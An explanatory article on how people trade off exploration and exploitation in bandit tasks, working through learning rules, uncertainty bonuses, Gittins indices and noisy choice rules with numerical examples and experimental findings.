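# How people explore in bandit tasks: uncertainty bonuses, noisy choice and the experimental evidence

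## Bandit tasks and how a model learns from rewards

A bandit task is an experiment in which a person chooses repeatedly between a few options with unknown average rewards, and learns about an option only by choosing it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine, and researchers call the options arms. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the task to study how people divide their choices between exploitation (taking the option that looks best so far) and exploration (trying a less familiar option to learn more about it).

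The two aims can conflict. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, describe a couple going out to dinner who can return to their favourite restaurant or try one they know nothing about. The favourite is the safer choice for tonight, but if the new place turns out to be better, the couple can go back to it for as long as they stay in town. That chance is worth risking one mediocre dinner if they are staying for a year, but they can't make use of the discovery if they leave tomorrow.

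Laboratory versions reduce this to pressing buttons for points. One of the simplest is a teaching example in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019). Two slot machines pay either one point or nothing, one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, and the player makes 1,000 choices. In other tasks, each arm pays a number of points that varies around its average. In a restless bandit, the averages also keep changing, whether or not anybody chooses the arm. Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, gave 14 people four slot machines of this kind. Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, repeated the task with 31 men and 300 trials per session. Random picking would select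 the best arm 25% of the time. After five trials the participants were already choosing it 49% of the time, and their later average was about 68%. So people learn quickly even when the average rewards keep changing. These results don't explain how people choose when the arm that looks best is not the one they know least about.

### Why the best policy is out of reach

Every bandit task has a best policy in principle. The way to find it is to work backwards from the last choice, where information has no further use and the right arm is the one with the highest estimated average. But the number of cases grows quickly. With two arms that give one point or nothing, each trial can go four ways (two choices, two outcomes), so ten trials allow more than a million different histories. A computer can still solve a short game exactly if the arms never change, because many of those histories amount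 to the same tally of wins and losses for each arm. Histories with the same tally can't be grouped this way when the arms drift, because the order of events also matters.

In one well-known exception, an arm changes only when somebody chooses it, and later rewards lose value at a constant rate. The problem then splits into a separate calculation for each arm, which produces a number called the Gittins index, and the best policy is to pick the arm with the highest index. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, points out that this policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in restless bandits, and that finding an exact policy for them is PSPACE-hard, which means computer scientists do not expect any fast method to exist. Daw and colleagues likewise call the optimal solution of their four-armed task computationally intractable.

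People have only a second or two for each choice, so they are presumably not doing a calculation that is too hard for computers. Researchers therefore propose approximate rules that people might use. Some rules add a bonus to the value of uncertain arms, others make choice partly random, and many models do both. Experiments are needed to show which of these rules people use, if any.

### Three sources of uncertainty

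"Uncertainty" can mean several different things here, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion. The couple do not know how good the new restaurant's food is on average. This is estimation uncertainty, and it shrinks with every visit. The kitchen also has good and bad nights, so a single dinner is an unreliable guide to the average. This night-to-night variation is called observation noise, and it remains however often they visit. The average itself may also change, for example if the chef leaves, and volatility is the rate at which averages change.

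Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, drew these distinctions within one restless task with six arms. They used "risk" for the uncertainty that remains even when the player knows the payoff probabilities, and "unexpected uncertainty" for sudden jumps in those probabilities. Other papers use different terms for much the same division. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, call observation noise "stochasticity", and they model volatility as a gradual drift.

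Observation noise and volatility are hard for a player to tell apart, because both make rewards vary more. A poor dinner may mean the chef had an off night, which is noise, or that the restaurant has a new chef, which is a lasting change. Piray and Daw show that the order of the rewards helps distinguish the two. Volatility makes consecutive rewards more correlated, because a change in the average persists, while observation noise makes them less correlated. A player needs to see many rewards to detect this difference. Most models assume that the player already knows both quantities.

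### The learning rule and the choice rule

A psychological model of a bandit task has two parts, a learning rule and a choice rule. The learning rule uses the rewards so far to estimate each arm's value. The choice rule uses those estimates, and sometimes the uncertainty about them, to set the probability of choosing each arm. Exploration normally enters through the choice rule, but it also depends on the learning rule's estimates.

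This division is an assumption. Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration*, warn that people may not compute values at all. Some learning algorithms that describe behaviour in similar tasks well adjust the tendency to choose each arm directly, without estimating what it pays. It is unclear what exploration would mean for such a learner, since there is no lower-valued option to choose. People also see patterns in random sequences, so a participant may have a more complicated picture of the machines than the researcher assumes. Almost all the evidence on exploration comes from models that estimate values, so it depends on this assumption.

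The older of the two common learning rules is the delta rule, also known as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. After each reward, the estimate of the chosen arm moves part of the way toward what the arm has just paid:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α is constant and lies between 0 and 1. Only the chosen arm's estimate changes. Suppose a player expects 50 points from each of two arms, then arm A gives 55, 49 and 52, and arm B gives 48 once. With α at 0.3, the estimate for A rises to 51.5, falls to 50.8, then rises to 51.1, and the estimate for B falls to 49.4.

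These numbers are sensible, but the delta rule keeps no record that the player has seen three rewards from A and only one from B. A model with this learning rule can give uncertain arms a bonus only by using a stand-in for uncertainty, such as the number of trials since the arm was last chosen. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) includes models of this sort.

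### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter keeps the missing record. For each arm it holds a belief in the form of a bell curve, with a mean (the estimated value) and a variance (the square of the standard deviation, or SD, which measures estimation uncertainty). After a reward, three steps update the belief about the chosen arm:

gain = variance of the belief / (variance of the belief + variance of the observation noise)

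new mean = old mean + gain × (reward − old mean)

new variance = (1 − gain) × old variance

The second line is the delta rule again, with the gain in place of the fixed learning rate. The gain is high when the player is very unsure and single rewards are reliable, and low when the player is fairly sure and single rewards are noisy. The third line narrows the belief after every reward, and narrows it more when the gain is high. If the bell curves and the noise assumptions are right, these updates follow from Bayes' rule. Piray and Daw present this as a rationale for error-driven learning, which psychologists had originally arrived at in other ways.

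We can run the same two arms through the filter, assuming the player starts with a mean of 50 and an SD of 20 for each arm, and individual rewards vary around an arm's average with an SD of 8. The SD of 8 comes from the Horizon task, a two-armed task that varies how many choices a game has left, as described in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020). The starting belief therefore has a variance of 400 and the noise has a variance of 64, so the first gain is 400 / 464, or 0.86.

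| Reward | Belief before: mean (SD) | Gain | Belief after: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 55 | 50.0 (20.0) | 0.86 | 54.3 (7.4) |
| A pays 49 | 54.3 (7.4) | 0.46 | 51.9 (5.4) |
| A pays 52 | 51.9 (5.4) | 0.32 | 51.9 (4.5) |
| B pays 48 | 50.0 (20.0) | 0.86 | 48.3 (7.4) |

The player ends with a belief of 51.9 (SD 4.5) about arm A and 48.3 (SD 7.4) about arm B. Both means are close to the average rewards, 52 and 48, but slightly nearer the starting value of 50. The SD for each arm depends only on how many rewards the player has seen from that arm, so B's would still be 7.4 if its reward had been 80.

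A looks better by 3.6 points, but the beliefs overlap so much that there is still about one chance in three that B has the higher average. Suppose the player would try B once more and then stay with whichever arm looks better. Trying B gives up 3.6 points on average. The new reward would lift B's estimate above A's in about a quarter of cases, and averaged over all cases, the information adds roughly 0.7 points to each later choice. Under this simple plan, trying B is worthwhile only if about six or more choices remain after it. A full solution would also have to consider every other plan, such as going back to A and then returning to B, which makes the calculation unmanageable.

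### When the averages drift

If the averages move, a belief also becomes outdated between trials. The filter therefore adds the variance of the drift to the variance of the belief about each arm on every trial. The new reward offsets this increase only for the arm just chosen. In Piray's formulation, the mean of an unchosen arm stays the same while its variance grows by the same amount each trial. If the arms in the example drift with an SD of 2.8 points per trial, as in the task of Chakroun and colleagues, and the player leaves B alone for ten trials, the SD of the belief about B rises from 7.4 to 11.6.

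In the actual task of Chakroun and colleagues, the averages also tend back toward 50, which limits the uncertainty. By their equations, the SD of an arm that nobody has chosen for a very long time levels off at about 15.5 points. In the stable example, the gain sinks toward zero as rewards accumulate, because there is less and less to learn. In the drifting task, where single rewards scatter with an SD of 4, the gain for an arm chosen on every trial settles at about 0.49. The latest reward then always counts for about half of the estimate, because the average has drifted since the older rewards.

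A learner should therefore learn faster when volatility is higher, because the old estimate is less reliable, and slower when observation noise is higher, because the new reward is less reliable. In the example, a scatter of 16 points instead of 8 would lower the first gain to 0.61. Piray and Daw cite experiments in which people adjusted their learning in each of these directions, although most of that work varied only one of the two quantities. A learner who cannot represent one of them will attribute its effects to the other. For example, someone who cannot represent noise will mistake ordinary scatter for change and learn faster when they should learn more slowly. To separate the two, the experiment in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026) had people move a bucket to catch coins dropped by an invisible bird,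 in four blocks that combined low and high volatility with low and high noise.

People followed the Kalman filter only partly in a study by Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*. They fitted a version of the filter in which the learning rate could start at one level and settle at another. The averages in their task stayed fixed within each game, so a learner who simply averaged the rewards would start with a rate of 1 and let it fall toward 0. The participants' rates did fall, but they started well below 1 and stopped well above 0, which means that people relied too much on their prior expectation and gave the latest rewards too much weight. The researchers suspect that memory was the cause, since earlier outcomes did not stay on the screen. But a player who wrongly believed that the machines drift would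 show the same preference for recent rewards, so the result does not settle the cause. It is still a good reason to treat the Kalman filter as a benchmark and a convenient approximation. Where rewards do drift, the filter has generally described choices better than the delta rule has.

### Fitting a model and checking it

To fit a model, a researcher runs it through one participant's choices and rewards and records the probability it assigns to each choice the participant made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and a computer searches for the parameter values (a learning rate, say, or the size of an uncertainty bonus) that maximize it. Extra parameters almost always raise the likelihood, so a high likelihood alone is weak evidence for a model. Wilson and Collins describe an extreme case, a "model" with one parameter for every choice, which fits the data perfectly but can't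 predict any new choices. Researchers therefore compare models on choices held out of the fitting, or penalize each model for its parameters. By an estimate of how well it would predict held-out choices, the best model of Chakroun and colleagues gave people's choices a typical probability of 0.55, which is well above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four arms but still leaves much of their behavior unexplained.

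A comparison ranks only the models included in it, and even the best-fitting one may be badly wrong. Wilson and Collins describe a case, first published by Palminteri and colleagues, in which a model that only repeats earlier choices fitted the data better than one that learns from reward. The data came from a learner that had successfully switched arms when the good arm turned bad. The winning model did not use reward, so it could not have produced that switch, and simulating it made this obvious. It is therefore better to simulate the fitted model and check whether it reproduces the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

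Simulation can also test whether fitting a model recovers its true parameter values. In a parameter recovery test, the researcher generates artificial choices from known values, fits the model to them, and compares the estimates with the known values. Tuzsus and colleagues did this with 100 simulated players of 300 trials each. The correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.76 for most parameters but only 0.49 for the one that sets how far back past choices influence the current one, and they advise caution in interpreting it. Among the three bandit tasks in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025), recovery was worst in the Horizon task. In a two-armed task, the parameters for value-guided and random exploration traded off strongly, with a correlation of −0.79, meaning that one could partly stand in for the other.

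The example shows how such a trade-off arises. Raising the player's starting expectation from 50 to 60 increases the estimate for A by only 0.5 points, because three rewards leave the prior with little weight. The estimate for B, which is based on a single reward, rises by 1.4. A higher starting expectation therefore favours the less familiar arm, as an uncertainty bonus would, and Zajkowski and colleagues found that the two could partly substitute for each other in their fits. A model that passes a recovery test may still have deeper problems. Wilson and Collins stress that the test is a best case, because the artificial data come from the same model that the researcher then fits, whereas real participants may not behave as that model assumes.

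### The confound between value and uncertainty

The most persistent difficulty is in the data rather than the fitting. Estimated value and uncertainty become negatively correlated because people who want to earn points choose good arms more often than bad ones, and they learn only about the arms they choose. After a while, they know the arms with high estimated values well and remain uncertain about the arms that look poor.

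Suppose the player in the example now picks arm B. They may have chosen it because they were uncertain about it, or they may have meant to take A and been careless, or chosen more or less at random. B is both the less certain arm and the lower-valued one, so the choice fits any of these explanations. Zajkowski and colleagues argue that the same ambiguity is present throughout the older literature, in which some researchers defined exploration as choosing the more informative option and others as choosing the lower-valued one. In ordinary bandit data, the two definitions cover largely the same choices, so a brain region linked to one will tend to look linked to the other.

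Running more trials does not help separate the effects of value and uncertainty on choice, because the two become more correlated as people learn. Drifting rewards do not solve the problem by themselves either, because the arms people neglect in a restless task are mostly the ones that looked poor, and these become more uncertain with every trial. Researchers can still try to separate the two effects with a statistical model, using the trials on which value and uncertainty diverge. But any error in the estimated values, such as one caused by a learning rule that leaves out a preference for recent rewards, can then appear as a spurious bonus for uncertainty or aversion to it.

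The cleaner remedy is to control the participant's early choices. Each game in the Horizon task opens with four forced choices, in which the computer dictates the arm. In some games the participant sees three rewards from one arm and one from the other, as with A and B above, and in the rest they see two from each. Because the experimenter decides which arm gets the extra samples regardless of its rewards, value and information are nearly uncorrelated on the first free choice. From the second free choice onward, participants' own choices affect how much they know about each arm, and Zajkowski and colleagues show that the correlation returns almost immediately. They therefore base most of their conclusions on the first free choice in each game.

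## The uncertainty bonus

On the first free choice of a Horizon task game, a participant may pick the less familiar arm even though it looks slightly worse. The simplest way to model this preference is to add points, called an uncertainty bonus, to an arm's estimated value because it is uncertain, and then compare the totals. A positive bonus produces directed exploration, and a negative one makes the participant avoid uncertain arms.

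### The upper confidence bound rule

The uncertainty bonus comes from statistics and machine learning. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores each arm by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest score. Reverdy and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, describe this as optimism. The player considers every average reward that an arm could plausibly have, given the evidence, and acts as if the best of them were true. If the player is too optimistic about an arm, choosing it corrects the error, because the arm soon yields low rewards and its bonus shrinks with every sample.

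In the best-known version, UCB1, the estimated value is the plain average of an arm's rewards, and the bonus (for rewards between 0 and 1) is

√(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices so far and n is how many of them went to this arm. The bonus falls when the player samples the arm and creeps up while they neglect it, so the player never writes off an arm for good. Computer scientists like the rule because they can prove something about its regret, the reward a player loses by not choosing the best arm every time. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that total regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices, and UCB1 keeps it to that order of growth.

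Psychologists mostly use a Bayesian form, which takes both ingredients from the learner's belief about the arm:

score = mean of the belief + weight × SD of the belief

In the Kalman filter example, the player's belief was 51.9 (SD 4.5) for arm A and 48.3 (SD 7.4) for arm B. With a weight of 1 on the SD, A scores 56.4 and B scores 55.7, so the player chooses A. With a weight of 2, A scores 60.9 and B scores 63.1, so the player chooses B. B's estimate is 3.6 points lower and its SD is 2.9 points larger, so the player chooses B when the weight exceeds about 1.24 (3.6 / 2.9).

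If a player's belief about an arm's average reward is normally distributed, the weight also corresponds to a percentile of that belief. A player with a weight of 1 judges each arm by the 84th percentile, and a player with a weight of 2 uses roughly the 98th. The rule does not specify how optimistic a person should be. Researchers who fit it to human choices usually estimate the weight from the data, and a negative estimate means that the person avoided uncertainty.

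### Why information is worth points

Optimism is a rule of thumb, but the theory behind the Gittins index best explains why an arm should get a bonus for being uncertain.

Suppose a player has only arm B. On each trial they can play B or retire and collect a fixed salary on every trial from then on. The problem is to find the smallest salary at which they should retire immediately. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, treats the salary as a second, perfectly safe arm. The player learns nothing by taking the safe arm, so if it is the right choice now, it will still be right on the next trial, and retirement is permanent.

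If choosing B meant playing it forever, the player should accept any salary above 48.3 instead. But they can try B and retire later if it pays badly, so they should turn down a salary slightly above 48.3. The break-even salary is the arm's Gittins index. The bonus is the amount by which the index exceeds the arm's estimated value, and it equals the value of being able to quit. Peter Whittle devised this version of the argument after John Gittins had defined the index another way. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) calls the break-even amount "the equitable surrender value".

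A restricted version, in which the player may try B just once before deciding for good, is easy to calculate. If each trial's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the player breaks even at a salary of about 52.8, a bonus of 4.6 points. With a discount factor of 0.5, future rewards count for much less and the bonus drops to 1.4. With 0.99, it rises to 8.7. For the true index, the player can try B as often as they like, so the bonus can only be higher. Edwards uses a one-try calculation as a quick lower bound, then narrows down the exact index by computer.

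The same reasoning implies that the bonus for a given belief should shrink as the choices run out and reach zero on the last one. In the Gittins index, however, the bonus changes only when the belief changes, because a player with a constant discount rate never gets closer to a last trial.

UCB1 instead gives uncertainty more weight as the number of choices already made increases. In the Bayesian version that Reverdy and colleagues propose, the weight rises from about 1.7 on the fifth choice to about 2.8 on the hundredth, however many choices are left. That suits an algorithm that may run indefinitely and must never stop trying a good arm, but it would be a mistake in a game of a hundred choices. So although UCB and the Gittins index both add a bonus to an estimate, they differ in when they imply a person should explore.

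### Different measures of what there is to learn

The bonus can depend on the belief's SD or, more simply, on a count of past choices. When the arms are stable and equally noisy, the two measures are nearly interchangeable, because the SD depends only on the count. In the formula of Reverdy and colleagues, the belief's SD equals the SD of single rewards divided by √(n + c), where n is the count and c is a constant that reflects how sure the player was at the start. In the example, c is 0.16, so the belief's SD is already close to 8/√n after one reward.

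A third candidate is expected information gain, the amount by which the next reward will reduce the player's uncertainty on average. For bell-shaped beliefs, Piray gives it as

½ ln(1 + variance of the belief / variance of the observation noise)

in units called nats. The fourth is the knowledge gradient, which is the amount by which one more reward from an arm would raise the estimated value of the best arm, on average. It is in points, so nobody has to decide how many points a nat is worth.

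The table below gives all four for the two arms. The last column is for a third arm: the player holds the same belief about it as about B, but its individual rewards have an SD of 16 points instead of 8.

| Measure | Arm A | Arm B | B with noisier rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of the belief (points) | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 1/√(number of past choices) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
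| Knowledge gradient (points per later choice) | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

All four measures favour B over A in the original example, so it is hard to tell them apart in a typical bandit experiment. They diverge when the noise differs between arms. The SD and the count measure how much the player doesn't know, and they don't change in the last column. Information gain and the knowledge gradient measure how much the player would learn from the next reward, and both fall by more than two thirds.

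The knowledge gradient also depends on the estimated values. If B's estimate were ten points lower, its SD and information gain would stay the same, but its knowledge gradient would fall from 0.70 to below 0.01, because one more reward would almost never make B look like the best arm. Of the four, the knowledge gradient comes closest to the retirement argument, in which information has value only if it might change a later choice.

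### The knowledge gradient as a model of people

To use the knowledge gradient as a choice rule, the player multiplies it by the number of choices left after the current one and adds the result to the estimated value. This amounts to assuming that the player will learn nothing after the current choice. The simple plan in the earlier example made the same assumption, and under it B was worth trying when at least about six choices remained afterward. The bonus is correctly zero on the last choice.

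The pretence can lead the player to choose wrongly. In an example from *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a player holds a prize of 10 and may open one or both of two boxes, paying 1 for each and keeping only the best prize at the end. The first box contains 14 with probability one half, the second contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If the player could open only one box, the first would be better (an expected 11.0 against 10.6). But the player can open the other box after finding one empty, which makes it better to start with the second (11.4 against 11.3). The correct order comes from comparing each box with a certain prize, as in the retirement argument. The first box is worth opening only if the certain prize is below 12, and the second only if it is below 13, so the second should be opened first. The loss is tiny here but can be arbitrarily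 large in other versions of the problem.

Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, tested the rule on data other researchers had collected from 451 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 games of 15 choices among four arms. Each arm either paid or did not, with a probability that stayed fixed throughout a game. Zhang and Yu compared four choice rules: the optimal policy, the knowledge gradient, "win-stay, lose-shift" (repeat a choice that paid, otherwise switch) and ε-greedy (take the arm with the best estimate, except on a fixed share of trials, when the choice is random). They combined every rule except win-stay, lose-shift with two kinds of Bayesian learner. One correctly assumed fixed payoff probabilities, while the other assumed that an arm's probability might be redrawn on any trial and so gave old rewards less weight.

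The forgetful learner with the knowledge gradient predicted held-out choices best, and forgetting improved the predictions of every rule that involved learning. According to the fit, people behaved as if each arm changed about once every five trials. This bears on whether people overweight recent rewards because they forget older ones, a question Zajkowski and colleagues left open. In the Amsterdam games, a running display of each arm's successes and failures stayed on the screen, so a mistaken belief that the arms change is a better explanation than poor memory, although some players may have ignored the display.

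The support for the knowledge gradient is weaker than the ranking suggests. When Zhang and Yu fitted the parameters to each person separately, ε-greedy with the forgetful learner did almost as well overall, even though ε-greedy takes no account of uncertainty. It predicted the early choices in a game better than the knowledge gradient did, and the later ones worse. This is a problem for the knowledge gradient because its bonus is largest early on, when there are many choices left to benefit. Zhang and Yu suggest that people may discount future rewards, which would make them greedier at the start than the rule allows. The models also did not capture how often people abandoned an arm that had just given a reward. The comparison did not include a UCB rule, so we can't tell from it whether the knowledge gradient describes people better than a bonus for the belief's SD would.

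### A UCB rule with noisy choices

Reverdy and colleagues built a UCB-type model of human choices. It scores each arm by the mean of the belief about its reward plus a weighted standard deviation, with the rising weight described above. A softmax rule then converts the scores into choice probabilities, so the arm with the highest score is the most likely choice but not a certain one. The researchers included this randomness because people's choices are noisy.

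For comparison with people, Reverdy and colleagues recruited 417 participants online, 326 of whom played a standard bandit game with 90 choices. The options were squares in a grid, and neighbouring squares had similar average rewards, which the instructions didn't mention. They sorted the players by how their regret grew. For 59% it grew in a straight line, so they were losing about as much per choice at the end as at the beginning. For 19% it followed a power law, and for 22% it grew only logarithmically, as it does for a very good algorithm.

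The model can reproduce both the straight-line and logarithmic patterns. A simulated player who had vague expectations and assumed the squares were unrelated produced a straight line. A second player, who expected neighbouring squares to give similar rewards, held firmer expectations and chose with less noise, produced the logarithmic curve and had less than a third of the first player's regret.

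The simulations show that the model could behave like people, but they are not evidence that people use a bonus. Reverdy and colleagues chose parameter values to match the shape of the regret curves. They did not fit the model to individual choices or compare it with a version that had no bonus. Both simulations used the same bonus formula. The good and poor players differed in prior knowledge and decision noise, so differences in performance between people need not reflect differences in how much they value uncertain options.

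### Drift raises the bonus, noise lowers it

In the retirement argument, the bonus depends on what a player can still learn, and in the table the player could learn less from a noisier arm with the same SD. Piray generalized this to arms whose averages drift and whose rewards are noisy. The break-even salary of such an arm always equals its estimated value plus a bonus. Higher volatility never lowers the bonus, and higher observation noise never raises it, even though both make the player less sure of the arm's current average.

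Adding noise to the rewards a player sees can't make a drifting arm worth more to that player. If one player sees the arm's rewards clearly and another sees them with extra random scatter, the first could always add the same kind of scatter themselves and follow the second player's plan. The first player can therefore do at least as well as the second.

Volatility should raise the uncertainty bonus because the player is free to retire. When a player is very unsure about an arm, the next reward may move the estimate a long way up or down. A large move up helps because the player stays and collects, while a large move down does little harm because they retire. Wider swings therefore help on average, so a more uncertain arm should get a larger bonus, all else equal. Volatility adds uncertainty before every trial, which makes the next reward more informative and leaves something to learn from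 later ones, whereas on a stable arm the bonus shrinks as the player learns.

A plain UCB rule sets its bonus by the width of the belief, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. The cause makes no difference to Thompson sampling either, which draws one random value from the belief about each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. Piray tested both rules in simulated games with four arms and 200 trials. When the arms differed only in noise, discounted regret was 100 points for UCB (with a weight of 2) and 105 for Thompson sampling, but 85 for a greedy player who always took the arm with the best estimate. When the arms differed only in volatility, both rules did much better than the greedy player, with regrets of 139 points for UCB and 142 for Thompson sampling against 323.

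Because the Gittins index is not guaranteed to be optimal in restless bandits, Piray also derived a practical rule, CAUSE, whose bonus takes account of both quantities. It lost 74 points in the first setting and 103 in the second. In two-armed games, where a computer could still find the optimal policy, CAUSE did about as well as that policy, while UCB and Thompson sampling fell 10% to 47% short of it. All these simulated players knew exactly how noisy and how volatile each arm was, which participants in an experiment rarely do.

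When the paper appeared in May 2026, Piray knew of no experiment that had tested whether people explore volatile arms more and noisy arms less. Such a test would need some care, because the result about noise applies when the player is equally unsure about the arms, and noise slows learning. If two untried arms have the starting belief from our example, but one has a scatter of 8 points and the other 16, then after one reward from each, the SD of the belief is 7.4 for the first arm and 12.5 for the second. The next reward would typically shift the estimate by about 5.1 points on the first and 7.7 on the second. A player whose estimates for the two arms were equal would then have more reason to try the noisier arm again. An experimenter who only counted choices of noisy arms could therefore see more exploration of them and wrongly conclude that the theory had failed.

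Piray found the same complication when simulating learners who misjudge their environment. A learner who could not represent noise, and so attributed it to drift, explored noisy arms 2.6 times as often as a learner who could tell the two apart. The simulation therefore predicts that people who confuse noise with change will explore noisy arms more often, but this prediction was also untested.

### Exploration without immediate reward

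In an ordinary bandit task, the wish to earn points makes it hard to measure how uncertainty affects choice, since the uncertain arm usually also looks worse. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy, 2026) removed this conflict by paying nothing during exploration. Participants saw a simulated room with four tables, each with two decks of cards. The cards came in two colours, and the goal was to learn which deck on each table held more of a given colour. On every trial the computer offered two tables, and the participant chose one and turned over a card from one of its decks. After a random number of trials, at least ten, participants took a test that paid 25 cents per correct answer.

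The researchers recruited 298 people online and analysed data from 194, excluding many for using other applications during the task or not following instructions. They had preregistered the target sample size after developing the analysis on an earlier group of 62.

The researchers compared three quantities that might guide the choice of table: the participant's current uncertainty about which deck was the right answer, the expected information gain from one more card, and exposure, meaning the number of cards already seen. All three are also candidates for the bonus in bandit models. The researchers calculated each quantity using an ideal Bayesian observer that saw the same cards. Uncertainty predicted the choices best, followed by information gain.

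Exposure, the number of times a player has sampled a table, is a poor measure of uncertainty when some tables are harder to learn than others. A player who uses exposure as a stand-in for uncertainty should prefer the table they have sampled less, but participants leaned toward tables they had already sampled more. Simulated players who cared only about uncertainty did the same. Some tables are harder to learn because their two decks are similar, so uncertainty about them stays high and people keep going back.

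Participants usually chose the table they were less sure about but, more surprisingly, preferred the one they knew better when they were very unsure about both. The preference reversed above a combined uncertainty of 1.28 nats, a level exceeded in about 22% of trials. The maximum is 1.39 nats, for someone who knows nothing about either table. If the two tables are equally uncertain, 1.28 nats corresponds to roughly two-to-one confidence about the better deck on each. A UCB rule with one fixed weight on uncertainty can't produce this reversal, because the weight would have to change sign.

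Above the threshold, the fitted preference for the better-known table is very steep, but it describes choices between two tables that were both almost unknown. Uncertainty about a single table can't exceed 0.69 nats, so in these choices the two tables' uncertainties can differ by no more than about 0.1.

Abir and colleagues suggest that avoidance saves mental effort, since a person who knows nothing about four tables may do better to stay with one for a while than to keep track of all four. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Participants tended to repeat their choice of whichever of the two tables they had sampled more recently, and they made these repeat choices faster and with less regard for uncertainty. Those who repeated more also showed stronger avoidance. In model comparisons for the main sample, adding a tendency to repeat improved the predictive score by about 2,640 units,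 compared with roughly 450 for using uncertainty in place of information gain.

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to make people avoid uncertainty. When many trials had passed since participants last visited the tables on offer, forgetting made their choices more random. They preferred the uncertain table less strongly and repeated their choices less often. When uncertainty was high, they still chose systematically, but avoided the uncertain table.

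It is less clear whether avoidance is a good strategy. Avoidance did not impair learning, according to the paper's summary, and participants who avoided uncertainty more did score slightly better on the test. But they also approached uncertainty more strongly the rest of the time, and once the researchers adjusted for that, stronger avoidance was associated with worse scores. The earlier group of 62 showed no reliable relationship either way. The researchers also only inferred from repeat choices that avoidance saves effort. They could not compare decision times directly, because the trials on which people avoided uncertainty were also the hardest. And because overall uncertainty is highest early in a round, before many cards have appeared, the switch could partly reflect how people like to begin. It remained when the researchers controlled for trial number, but they note that a firmer test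 would raise uncertainty in the middle of a round, for instance by introducing a new table.

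## Noisy choice rules and what they predict

A player who follows a UCB rule exactly will make the same choice whenever the scores are the same. People are less consistent and sometimes take the arm with the lower score. This inconsistency can be a way of exploring, because a player who sometimes departs from the best-looking arm learns about the others without having to work out which are worth learning about. Psychologists mostly use three rules for noisy choice: epsilon-greedy, softmax and Thompson sampling. They differ in what a player has to know to use them.

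### Epsilon-greedy and softmax

Under epsilon-greedy, the player takes the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks an arm at random. With ε at 0.2 and two arms, A and B, a player whose estimate is higher for A takes A 90% of the time and B 10%, because half of the random picks land on A. In the version that Fox and colleagues describe, a random pick excludes the best-looking arm, so the split would be 80 to 20. The rule uses only the ranking of the estimates, so in the first version the player takes B 10% of the time whether its estimate is 48.3 or 8.3, as long as A's is higher.

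Softmax also uses the size of the difference. For two arms,

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−V / temperature))

where V is the estimated value of A minus that of B. The temperature is the decision noise, in the same units as the rewards. V is 3.6 points in the example, so at a temperature of 5 the player picks A about 67% of the time. A temperature of 1 would raise that to 97%, and a temperature of 50 would lower it to 52%, which is close to tossing a coin. Many papers report the inverse temperature instead, so that a higher number means less noise.

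The two rules make different predictions when there is a third arm, C, with an estimate of 30. An epsilon-greedy player with ε at 0.2 picks B and C equally often, about 7% of the time each. A softmax player with a temperature of 5 picks B 32% of the time and C less than 1%. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports simulations in which more epsilon-greedy noise led to more choices of a clearly bad option, while more exploration by Thompson sampling or UCB did not. Researchers can therefore detect epsilon-greedy noise by including such an option. Fox and colleagues cite work that measured how choice depends on value without assuming a formula, and the resulting curve combined the two rules.

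We can also think of a softmax player as adding random noise to each arm's estimate and choosing the arm with the higher total. At a temperature of 5, the noise in the difference between the two arms has an SD of about 9 points on every trial, regardless of how much the player knows about the arms.

### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, the noise comes from the player's uncertainty. The player draws a random value from its belief about each arm and picks the arm with the higher draw. With the beliefs in the example (mean 51.9, SD 4.5, for A and mean 48.3, SD 7.4, for B), the draws on one trial might be 49.5 for A and 54.0 for B, so the player picks B. On the next trial they might be 53.2 for A and 45.1 for B, so it picks A.

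For two arms with independent bell-shaped beliefs, there is a formula for how often this happens. The difference between the two draws is itself bell-shaped. Its mean is V, and because variances of independent quantities add, its variance is the sum of the two variances. The square root of that sum is total uncertainty, or TU:

TU = √(variance of A's belief + variance of B's belief)

The player picks A whenever the difference is above zero, so

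probability of A = Φ(V / TU)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the example TU is 8.7 points, so the player picks A with probability Φ(3.6 / 8.7), or about 66%. This is also the probability that A really is the better arm, given what the player believes. The one chance in three that B has the higher average is the one time in three that a Thompson sampler tries it.

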